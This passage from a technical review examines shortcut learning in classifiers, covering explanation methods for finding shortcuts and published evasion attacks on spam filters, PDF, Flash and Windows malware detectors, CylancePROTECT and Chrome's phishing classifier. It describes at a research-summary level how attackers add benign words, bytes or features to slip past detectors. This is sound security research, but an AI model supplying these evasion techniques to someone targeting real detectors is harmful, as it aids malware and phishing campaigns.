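On 3dshapes, integrated gradients maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing unusual in those maps. They suggest that learning a shortcut can change how a network processes images unrelated to it.

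"Explainer Divergence Scores" also criticises the earlier similarity measures. In its test with artificial explanations, the known-signal measure hardly distinguished an ideal map, which scored 1.000, from pure noise, which scored 0.965. The paper's own measure gave them 0.82 and 0.51. This objection may apply mainly to simple images, since Adebayo and colleagues report that unrelated natural images have a similarity below 0.005.

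The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether explanations look different and whether people act on them, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a classifier can learn to detect the shortcut from them. That classifier was trained on 70 models with the same planted signal, each labelled as spurious. An auditor who could produce those models would already know the shortcut. A better test for unknown shortcuts would be to train the classifier on some signals and test it on others.

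### Shortcuts too faint for a map

Some of the researchers who found the silence shortcut in fake speech later proposed that websites add hard-to-notice shortcuts to their pictures, so that companies that copy the pictures cannot train useful models on them (Müller, Burgert and colleagues, 2023, *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*).

Four test signals imitated faults in data collection: specks of dust, a slight change of colour, distortion at the edge of the lens, and a faint pattern from a camera sensor. On chest X-rays, each signal reduced accuracy on clean test images from 93.7% to about 34–36%, close to random guessing among three classes.

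To see whether explanations would reveal the signals, the researchers measured how much each affected model's maps differed from a clean model's. Maps from two clean models also differ somewhat, so the researchers trained a second clean model for comparison. Grad-CAM, one of the methods they used, works from a late layer of the network.

| Explanation | Second clean model | Dust | Colour | Lens | Sensor |
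|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Plain gradient | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The sensor pattern stood out with three of the four methods. The colour change and the lens distortion changed the maps about as little as retraining a clean model did, although they had ruined the X-ray classifier. The paper's abstract says that simple shortcuts are difficult to detect with explanations, while its conclusion says that explanations can indicate them. The table is consistent with both statements, because whether explanations reveal a shortcut depends on which shortcut it is.

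These distances may also understate what a person could notice. Dust covers only a few pixels, so it barely changes a distance calculated over the whole map. Müller and colleagues report that SmoothGrad maps of affected models highlighted the specks of dust and the outer edge of the image. A colour change, like blur, has no particular location to highlight.

### Explanations of security detectors

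Many security detectors use named features, such as the permissions an app requests, and an analyst may recognise an irrelevant name more easily than a faint pattern of pixels. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, applied six explanation methods to four security systems. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and the fourth, VulDeePecker, looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

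In all four tasks, the experts found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions. Nobody had planted these features, so this is better evidence than the image experiments that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut in a detector, at least when experts examine the explanations. It doesn't show how many shortcuts the experts missed, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in real data.

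The choice of explanation method also matters. For one snippet of code, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored two variables as evidence for VulDeePecker's prediction, while LIME scored them as evidence against it. LEMNA, a method designed for security, gave high scores to so many parts of the snippet that it was of little use. An analyst looking for a suspicious feature could have reached a different conclusion with each method.

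Warnecke and colleagues compared the methods on six criteria. Explanations should identify the features the detector uses, and they should be short, because an analyst can look over a whole picture but not a list of thousands of features. They should also be available for every input, stay the same between runs, resist manipulation by an attacker and be reasonably fast to compute. Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall.

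*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) applies similar criteria to detectors of network attacks. To test whether an explanation identifies the right features, the paper removes the top-ranked features in steps and measures how much the detector's accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the detector used those features. If accuracy hardly changes, the explanation may be wrong, or the detector may be able to rely on other cues, as the VPN classifier could. To test stability, the paper generates the explanations three times and counts how many of the top features recur.

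An explanation could meet all six criteria and still fail to expose a shortcut, if nobody recognises that a feature doesn't belong.

### Programs that propose suspects

People do better when they know what to look for, so a program could propose features for them to test. One such program, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

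In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for several shortcuts that affect different parts of an image collection. Their method requires three models. The first is the classifier under audit. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced across the classes, which makes the shortcut less useful. The third learns to predict the attribute, such as whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman.

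The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their attribution in each model. It removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced model can explain, then checks whether the remainders agree. If they do, the audited classifier probably relies on the parts of the image where the attribute is visible. The method then groups images with similar patterns.

This makes some failures easy to find. In one group from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier got nine of the ten most typical images wrong. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, so the group closely matches the known weakness with blond men.

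The method can't discover an attribute that nobody thought of, because it starts from one that someone has already suspected and labelled. It shows where a shortcut appears and which images it affects. Achara and colleagues suggest first finding candidate attributes with other programs, which search for groups of images with many errors.

It is also uncertain whether explanations mark the shortcut's location correctly. If the marked regions contained the shortcut and little else, hiding them should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. Achara and colleagues hid an eighth of each image in 20 comparisons across five datasets, and the gap narrowed in only five of the comparisons. The largest reduction was 11.8 percentage points, in a comparison on chest X-rays. The gap widened in all four comparisons on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.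 The staining or the scanner's colours may identify the hospital in these images, and both are spread across the image. Achara and colleagues do not regard this test as conclusive, because covering part of an image can itself cause a classifier to make errors.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that comes closer to finding shortcuts in text that nobody has named. It gives a large language model samples of the training text without their labels and prompts it to list superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program then corrects faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

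UNMASK then runs an intervention test on the classifier. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second model checks the edit. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the linked label falls by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including negation as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. The intervention test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was associated with ten times higher odds of its label in the data, but neither model relied on it.

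The researchers also tested UNMASK on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" go with a label because they express the opinion the classifier has to detect. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test on two collections. They wanted this result, but it comes from one model and one training run.

Human annotators had marked eight demographic identities in a collection of online comments. Without access to those annotations, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female".

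The sentence-pair result is weaker evidence than it looks that explanations can find unknown shortcuts. Researchers had published the negation and word-overlap patterns years earlier, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. A private dataset with an unpublished shortcut would be a harder test.

The intervention test also has errors. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred in one text, the program usually removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate how much each pattern contributes.

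UNMASK can also find only shortcuts that its code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this excludes differences of topic and style. They did not test security detectors. Some shortcuts known in those detectors would be easy to express in code, such as the Google Play address in harmless apps, but compression traces in a photograph would be harder.

A program can instead search the features a network has learned internally, without needing code that describes them. Ravuru and Srivastava write that Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this for image models, but that the directions they recover have no readable meaning. An analyst would still have to work out what each one represents.

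When a search finds nothing, the reason can be unclear. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages of UNMASK on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. In one of the dataset's six parts, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. They could not tell whether that part had no superficial patterns or only ones their code could not express.

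## How does a shortcut let an attacker evade a detector?

An attacker can exploit a shortcut only if they can change the cue the detector relies on, the change lowers the detector's malicious score, and the malicious input still works afterward.

Several shortcuts described above meet all these conditions. A malicious Android app still runs after an attacker adds the official store's web address to it, and a fake picture can still deceive people after compression. An attacker can also remove a cue that the detector treats as a sign of an attack, for example by closing the connection after each Heartbleed attack.

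Other shortcuts don't help an attacker who can't change the feature the detector relies on. A detector that flags every program built with an unusual compiler will raise false alarms on harmless programs, but malware authors gain nothing from this shortcut unless they can switch compilers.

Core features are usually harder to change than shortcuts. For example, a malicious document needs the code that exploits a flaw, so removing that code would disable the attack. Attackers often add harmless content instead. This can work against any detector except a monotone classifier, whose maliciousness score never falls when content is added.

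### One changed cue

The two-feature detector from the earlier example gives the core feature a weight of 2.20 and the shortcut a weight of 2.94. It flags a file if the weighted sum is positive. A malicious file scores 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 when both features correctly indicate malware.

Suppose attackers make the shortcut point to "benign" in every malicious file. A malicious file whose core feature is right now scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the detector lets it through. One whose core feature is wrong scores −2.20 − 2.94 = −5.14. The detection rate therefore falls from 95% to zero, although the core feature still points to "malicious" in 90% of the malicious files.

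The detector would still be 95% accurate on the developers' held-out test set, because that set contains no altered files. Its false-positive rate would also stay at 5%, since nobody has changed the benign files.

### How harmless words hide spam

Spam is the simplest real case, because the features are mostly words and anyone can add words to a message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), described naive Bayes as the most popular spam filter of the time. During training, such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then gives a new message the score

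ln[P(spam)/P(legitimate)] + Σ ln[P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate)]

where the sum covers the words in the message. A word that is more common in spam raises the score, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers it. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another.

A spam filter might give a message a score of +4, which corresponds to a 98% probability of spam. The spammer adds words that are each about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and each one subtracts 0.5 from the score. Eight of them bring the score to 0, and a ninth brings it to −0.5, a spam probability of 38%. If the threshold is 0, the message then gets through.

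The suspicious words are still in the message and count as much as before. None of the nine added words is strong evidence on its own, but the filter counts each one in full, as if it were independent of the others. The link between the added words and legitimate mail is spurious, because adding them to an unwanted advertisement does not make it any less unwanted.

### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, whereas methods for handling changing data usually assume that the changes are unrelated to the classifier.

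In the game, the spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some amount for each change to it. The spammer looks for the changes that would make the filter accept the message with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and it loses more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through.

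Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many of the spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

| Changes the spammer could afford | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
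| 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

To check whether a legitimate-looking message could be disguised spam, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. If the spammer makes only the changes needed to get past the ordinary filter, undoing any one of them would make that filter block the message again. The adversary-aware filter looks for messages like this.

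The adapted filter's good results depend on the spammer behaving as expected. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer did not know the filter had adapted. Lowd and Meek call such assumptions unrealistic. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would probably avoid the pattern the filter detects.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds, with both sides learning from the previous round. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers had made a harmless word common in spam, it stopped helping them, so they dropped it. The word then became rare in spam again, the next filter treated it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammers went back to it. The link between the word and the label depended on what the filter had most recently learned.

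### How many words does a spammer need?

Lowd and Meek studied spammers who know much less. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 later messages. Both methods add up word weights, but maximum entropy fits them to predict the labels as well as possible. They set both filters to a false-positive rate of 10%, partly because some of the users' labels were wrong.

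At that setting, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but its more extreme weights potentially made it easier to fool. The word most helpful to a spammer supplied 63% of the change needed to get a typical blocked message past it, compared with 13% for the most helpful word in naive Bayes.

A spammer must first find these words. In a passive attack, the spammer guesses them from public text without access to the filter. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. The table gives the estimated number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. For each passive method, the figure is for the most effective text collection.

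| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | made messages look more like spam | made messages look more like spam |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Common in ordinary English and relatively rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| The first helpful words found with test messages | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
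| The most helpful words found with test messages | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

Random words backfired because much of the spam at the time already contained them. Guessing was effective because of the comparison with spam, but a spammer could not be sure which collection of text to use. The collection that worked best against naive Bayes worked worst against maximum entropy, and vice versa.

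Sending test messages removed this uncertainty and exposed the weakness of the maximum-entropy filter. The number of test messages worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for a campaign that gets 10 million e-mails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

A spam filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but this would not help for long, because spammers can put the words into plausible sentences. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would only force spammers to send more test messages. Training the maximum-entropy filter to use smaller weights forced spammers to use 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than the naive Bayes filter.

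Lowd and Meek found only one effective response, frequent retraining. In their test, the spammer could add up to 100 words from a list of 1,000. When the words came from the more thorough search, naive Bayes blocked 87.2% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 messages to the training data, with the spam among them altered in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the altered spam as they had of the unaltered spam.

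In this test, the spammer could not look for new words after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new lists of words. The alternating rounds in the study by Dalvi and colleagues suggest that developers who can't do this may have to keep retraining indefinitely.

### Newer tests of spam filters

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of four attacks on spam filters that used naive Bayes or support vector machines (SVMs), another common type of classifier. Adding or substituting words significantly reduced the filters' accuracy, while obscuring words or breaking them up had limited effect. This is probably because hiding a suspicious word removes only that word's contribution, whereas a spammer can keep adding harmless words.

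Attackers can also calculate which words to add. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes an earlier "magic word" attack, which uses the gradient to find small changes in a message's numerical features that would make the filter accept it. The attack then searches for words that produce those changes. It worked against traditional machine-learning models in every scenario its developers tried.

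A more recent test suggests that filters that depend heavily on text still have this weakness. *PhishSigma++* (2026) padded malicious e-mails with increasing amounts of harmless text. The performance of text-heavy detectors collapsed because the padding diluted the words they relied on, and the older filter SpamBayes failed in much the way Lowd and Meek described. The paper's own detector uses relations between different types of entity in a message, and its detection rate on phishing e-mails fell by less than one percentage point.

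That last result needs an independent check because the detector's developers ran the test themselves. Padding the body of a message also changes the words more directly than the relations, so a harder test would let the attacker change the relations too. The comparison mixes models the researchers fitted with ready-made ones they only ran, which makes differences between the detectors hard to interpret.

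*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* also mentions filters based on multiple-instance learning, whose developers claim that they resist added words better. Such a filter splits a message into parts and can classify the whole message as spam because of one part, so harmless text in one part can't simply cancel the evidence in another.

### Evasion that needs no shortcut

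Added words exploit cues that the filter learned from its training data, but some adversarial examples work without a shortcut.

An attacker can evade a detector by making small changes to many features, because their effects add up. Suppose a detector adds up 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every feature by 0.05 in the attacker's favour lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, although each change contributes only 0.0005. None of these features has to be spurious. Each could be weakly related to the task, and together they could predict the label well on new data from many sources, yet still be vulnerable to these small changes.

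Attackers can easily alter a photograph by shifting every pixel slightly, but changing an arbitrary byte in a program may stop it from running. Attackers therefore tend to evade malware detectors by making larger changes in places where this won't break the program.

Another reason is that training places little constraint on how a model treats inputs unlike any in its training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, showed how an attack can end up among such inputs. Their detector gives each input x a score g(x) and flags it if the score is not negative. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

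g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the input has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can change. The gradient shows which change lowers the score fastest. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker aim for the lowest possible score, because a slightly stricter threshold would catch an input that had only just passed.

The method was tested on detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The simulated attacker could only increase these counts, because adding objects to a PDF is easy while removing them may corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear SVM with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

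For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every file. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached a limit, then moved on to the next. The keywords it changed most often occurred mainly in legitimate files, so adding them to a malicious PDF was like adding harmless words to spam.

Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but this was due to a weakness in the attack. Their scores barely change for inputs far from the decision boundary, so the gradient often gave the attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then had the attack minimise g(x) − λp(x), where p(x) estimates how common similar inputs are among benign files and λ sets the weight given to p(x). The attack now moved towards benign files even where the score was flat, and it evaded the neural networks far more often.

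Biggio and colleagues showed the difference between the two goals by altering an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it 7. When they aimed only to change the classifier's score, the result looked little like a 7. It had moved away from the known examples of 3 without coming close to those of 7. When they also required the image to resemble real examples, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

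The attacker did not need access to the PDF detector's internal settings. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files labelled by the real one, which had learned from 500, and used the substitute to plan the attack. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often as files planned with access to its settings.

### When does retraining help?

Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, named two kinds of evasion, blind-spot and mimicry. In blind-spot evasion, the altered input is far from all the training data, and the detector happens to classify it as benign. Retraining on such inputs should enable the detector to recognise them. In mimicry evasion, the altered input has the same features as benign data, so retraining cannot help because the detector has no information that distinguishes the altered input from benign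 data.

Maiorca and colleagues split the damage from an attack accordingly. Let f* be the best detector for the original data and f′ the best detector for the altered data, and let E and Eₐ be the error rates on the original and altered data. Then

Eₐ(f*) − E(f*) = [Eₐ(f′) − E(f*)] + [Eₐ(f*) − Eₐ(f′)]

The first bracket, called feature vulnerability, is the damage that remains after the best possible retraining. The second, called learning vulnerability, is the damage that retraining can undo.

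In the two-feature example, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the error rate rises from 5% to 52.5% when attackers make the shortcut look benign in every malicious file. Retraining on the altered data can lower the error rate to 9.75% at best, because the core feature still works. If attackers could also make the core feature look benign, a detector would have to flag 85.5% of benign files to catch the malicious ones.

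The choice of retraining data also matters. The table shows the best rule for each training set, along with a detector that ignores the shortcut.

| Detector | Detection rate, unaltered malware | Detection rate, altered malware | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Retrained with altered malware only | 4.5% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Retrained with equal shares of altered and unaltered malware | 99.5% | 90% | 14.5% |
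| Core feature only | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A detector trained only on altered malware learns the shortcut in reverse. None of the malicious files in its training data have the feature value that originally indicated malware, so it treats that value as proof that a file is harmless. Attackers can then evade it again by no longer altering their files, much as the spammers returned to words they had dropped. Training on both altered and unaltered malware prevents this but causes more false alarms.

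Maiorca and colleagues built detectors for malicious files in Flash, a format then widely used for web animations and games, from 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files. The features counted parts of a file's structure and calls to built-in functions. Their simulated attacker could only increase these counts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the SVM detectors caught none of the malicious files after 100 changes. Retraining with 3,000 altered examples added to the training data brought little improvement.

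To find out why, the researchers estimated how much the altered malware overlapped with benign files. They used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 when two distributions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Half the coefficient is an upper limit on the error rate of the best possible detector. After 100 changes, the attack on the original detector had raised this limit by 0.076, and the attack on the retrained one had raised it by 0.131. Retraining had forced the attack to imitate benign files more closely, which the features made possible.

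These figures are only a rough guide because they are limits on the error rate, not the rate itself, and are calculated as if both classes had bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. But they fit the researchers' explanation that none of the features was much more common in malware than in benign files. An attacker who can only add content could then make the two look alike.

Another detector, a random forest that combines many decision trees, still caught 40% of the altered files. Maiorca and colleagues had designed the attack against an SVM, so they do not conclude that the forest is safer.

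Retraining with artificially altered examples did help with a different problem, recognising new malware. The researchers trained detectors on malware first seen before 2016 and tested them on 787 malicious files from 2016. Adding the altered examples raised one SVM's detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1%. Retraining can therefore make a detector better at recognising new malware and still leave it open to an attacker who targets its features.

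### Can a successful evasion be traced to a cue?

If an attack works by exploiting a shortcut, an explanation of the detector's wrong answer should point to the features that the attacker changed. Amich and Eshete checked this for eight models in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021). Five used records of what Windows programs did when they ran, two used features of Windows program files from the EMBER dataset, and one recognised handwritten digits.

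For the malware models, the attack added features until the model classified a malicious program as benign. Amich and Eshete then estimated whether each change had pushed the model towards the wrong answer, using LIME for the malware and SHAP for the digits. They counted an altered input as strongly correlated with its changes if more than half of them had done so.

On average, only 55% of the altered inputs met this standard, but the share varied widely by model: 95% and 97% for the two EMBER models, 33% to 67% for the models of program behaviour, and 44% for the digit model. On average, 36% of the changes worked against the attacker by pushing towards the correct answer.

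Not every successful evasion, then, has an explanation that matches the changes behind it. The other 45% may still have had an identifiable cue, because the measure counts changes without considering how strong they are. If one change out of ten flips the answer and the other nine do nothing, the input counts as weakly correlated, even though the one effective change could still have exploited a shortcut. A strong correlation also doesn't show that the changed features were spurious, because core features can affect a model's answer too.

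The explanations may also have been wrong. Amich and Eshete note that LIME fits a linear model, which may describe complex models such as random forests poorly. Some altered inputs failed to fool the model even though, according to LIME, most of the changes should have helped the attacker. The researchers altered only the numerical features and did not build working programs, so some of the changes might be impossible in practice.

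The attacker then used explanations to find which features supported the correct answer, and changed only those. This lowered the models' accuracy by a further 13 percentage points on average, and four of the five models of program behaviour got every answer wrong. The average share of strongly correlated inputs rose from 55% to 81%. For the random forest it was still only 49%, even though the attack now succeeded every time. This makes a weak correlation a less reliable sign that the attack had no clear cause.

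An explanation that lists a detector's most influential features can therefore show an attacker which cue to change, just as it can show a developer which shortcut to remove. Keeping explanations secret offers limited protection, because methods such as LIME need only the detector's outputs. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only to add one word to a test message and check whether the filter still blocked it. An auditor would use the same kind of intervention test to confirm a shortcut.

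## What happened when malware and phishing detectors were tested?

In July 2019, researchers at the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber reported that they could get known malware past CylancePROTECT by adding text from a popular video game. CylancePROTECT was a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. Other researchers have tested a malware detector that reads raw bytes, the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser and the malware scanner in Gmail. The researchers evaded all of these detectors to some extent, but not always through a shortcut, and in most cases they beat only one part of a larger product.

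### Video-game text in an antivirus product

CylancePROTECT scored each file from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the hacking tool Mimikatz scored −852 before the researchers added the game's text and +999 afterwards. The added text did not change what the program did. A score so close to the maximum suggests that the text counted as strong evidence of a benign file, rather than just weakening the evidence of malware.

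Reports differ on how often the bypass worked. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that tracks software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that it worked on about 85% of the malicious files the researchers tried, but only 50% in Cylance's internal tests. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts the researchers' figure at over 83% of 384 files, and SC Media puts it at almost 90%. The CERT notice doesn't describe the files Cylance tested, so the gap between 85% and 50% is hard to explain. CERT concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

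The cue probably came at least partly from the developers' choices. SC Media reports that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files (marked them as safe), perhaps to prevent false alarms. CERT Coordination Center also mentions unusual design choices meant to provide whitelisting. If these accounts are right, the developers themselves strengthened the link between the game and the benign label. That link held for the game's own files but was spurious for any other file that contained the same text.

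Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first giving the company a chance to fix the problem, and Cylance released a patch three days later. The patch had three parts:

- Cylance added checks to the parser, the software that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulated features.
- It changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

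Cylance denied the researchers' claim that the technique was a "universal bypass". The company said it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances, and that the patch had fully fixed the problem.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the known text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the detector by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from successful attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder.

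Both views can be true, because Cylance was describing the reported flaw and the CERT Coordination Center was describing flaws that nobody had yet reported. The traffic classifier nPrintML gives some support to the second view, because it remained accurate after researchers removed its most revealing features and retrained it.

### Bytes that Windows ignores

In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues examined MalConv, the network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. They used integrated gradients with an empty file as the baseline. The headers that tell Windows how to load a program received more attribution than any other part of the file. The older DOS header also received some, although Windows uses only two of its values. Demetrio and colleagues suggested that MalConv may have learned a spurious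 correlation between a file's label and how its headers are formed.

They then tried to evade MalConv by changing only DOS header bytes that Windows ignores. An algorithm used the network's gradients to choose new values for 58 bytes, and repeated this until the network classified the file as benign or the algorithm reached a limit. It succeeded with 52 of 60 malicious programs. The attack added nothing to the file, whereas earlier attacks on MalConv had added bytes at the end or filled the gaps between sections.

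The result seems to conflict with later measurements by Perasso and colleagues, who found that the DOS header received only 7% of MalConv's attribution for malicious files, while the code received 51%. Part of the difference arises because Perasso and colleagues squared the attributions and Demetrio and colleagues did not. The summary of the 2019 paper also goes further than its data, because it says the network learned nothing meaningful from the code section, while the paper describes that section's influence as large.

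But tampering with a region that has low attribution can still change the detector's answer. Attribution measures how much the bytes now in the file contribute to the score, and an attacker can replace them with bytes that have a much stronger effect. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a large weight and a value near zero has almost no attribution, yet raising its value can reverse the answer.

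The attack proves that bytes with no effect on a program can change its label. It is weaker evidence that MalConv had learned a shortcut, because the computed values may have been unlike any header in the training data. In that case, the attack exploited the network's failure on unfamiliar input rather than a learned correlation. Putting unmodified headers from benign programs into the malicious files would distinguish between the two explanations, because those headers could mislead the network only through what it had learned about benign files.

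Demetrio and colleagues note that the changes would not fool a human expert, who could easily replace the altered header with a normal one. A product could do the same automatically before classifying a file. The attacker also needed full access to the network, which was easy to get in this case because its developers had published it.

### The phishing filter in Chrome

A phishing page imitates a trusted website, such as a bank's, to trick visitors into revealing passwords or other private information. Google's Chrome browser checks each address against a list of known phishing pages and runs a classifier on pages not on the list. Liang, Su and colleagues tested this classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* in 2016, when Chrome had more than a billion users.

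The classifier used logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum into a probability. It had 2,130 weights. One was a constant, and each of the others belonged to a rule based on one to four features of the page's address, structure or words. The score was

z = w₁ + Σ wᵢ × (product of the values of the features in rule i)

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where w₁ is the constant and the sum covers the other rules. Chrome treated a page as phishing if the score was at least 0.5, which is the same as z being at least 0. Rules with negative weights lowered the score, so adding the features in those rules could make a phishing page look legitimate.

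Google had scrambled the features to keep them secret, but the browser runs on the user's computer, where anyone can study it without limit. Liang and colleagues worked out every feature in 84.8% of the rules and at least one feature in another 9.2%.

They then altered 100 real phishing pages and opened them in the current version of Chrome, which failed to detect any of them. Adding a single feature was enough for many of the pages, and adding features of any one kind was enough for all of them.

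| Kind of feature added | Fewest needed | Average | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Page structure | 1 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Words | 1 | 3.7 | 17 |

One page imitated the Chase Bank login page and had a score of 0.9986. Adding six terms lowered the score to 0.2784 without changing the page's purpose. The sum z fell from 6.57 to −0.95, so each term contributed about −1.25 on average. Spammers exploited the same weakness in naive Bayes filters.

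Liang and colleagues also got all 100 pages past the filter by removing at most five suspicious features from each. This was harder because some features appeared in both positively and negatively weighted rules, so removing one could also remove evidence that the page was legitimate.

An attacker can make a phishing page seem legitimate to the classifier by adding features that visitors don't see, which leaves the visible page unchanged. Google's developers had expected evasion to be limited or expensive, because they thought a page disguised as legitimate would no longer resemble the site it was imitating.

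As a defence, Liang and colleagues proposed using a deep neural network, because its internal features would be too complex for an attacker to interpret. Google later added a neural network to Chrome that classifies a small screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). They copied the network from the browser, rebuilt it in a form that provides gradients, and used the gradients to make faint changes to the appearance of 135 real phishing pages. All 135 got past the network. The earlier proposal went wrong because an attacker who has the gradients doesn't need to understand the features.

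The older classifier was still in use, and the method from 2016 still worked against it. The classifier flagged only 20 of the 135 pages, so those were the only pages that required the method.

The 2023 test does not show that the neural network relied on a shortcut, because the researchers searched for any pixel changes that worked and did not trace them to a correlation in the training data. They ran the test on a local server, using a version of the browser they had modified to check local pages. They also selected pages that the network originally flagged, so the result does not measure how many unaltered phishing pages the network misses. Two simple defences let the network recognise most of the altered pages again.

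Attackers with less knowledge may achieve much less. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that realistic, easy changes to phishing websites reduced the performance of research detectors by 3% to 10%. The most realistic attacks had no statistically significant effect on some detectors. *SpacePhish* calls these detectors immune, but the effect may have been too small for the test to detect.

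### Sending malware through Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested Gmail's scanning of attachments. The researchers were from Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission.

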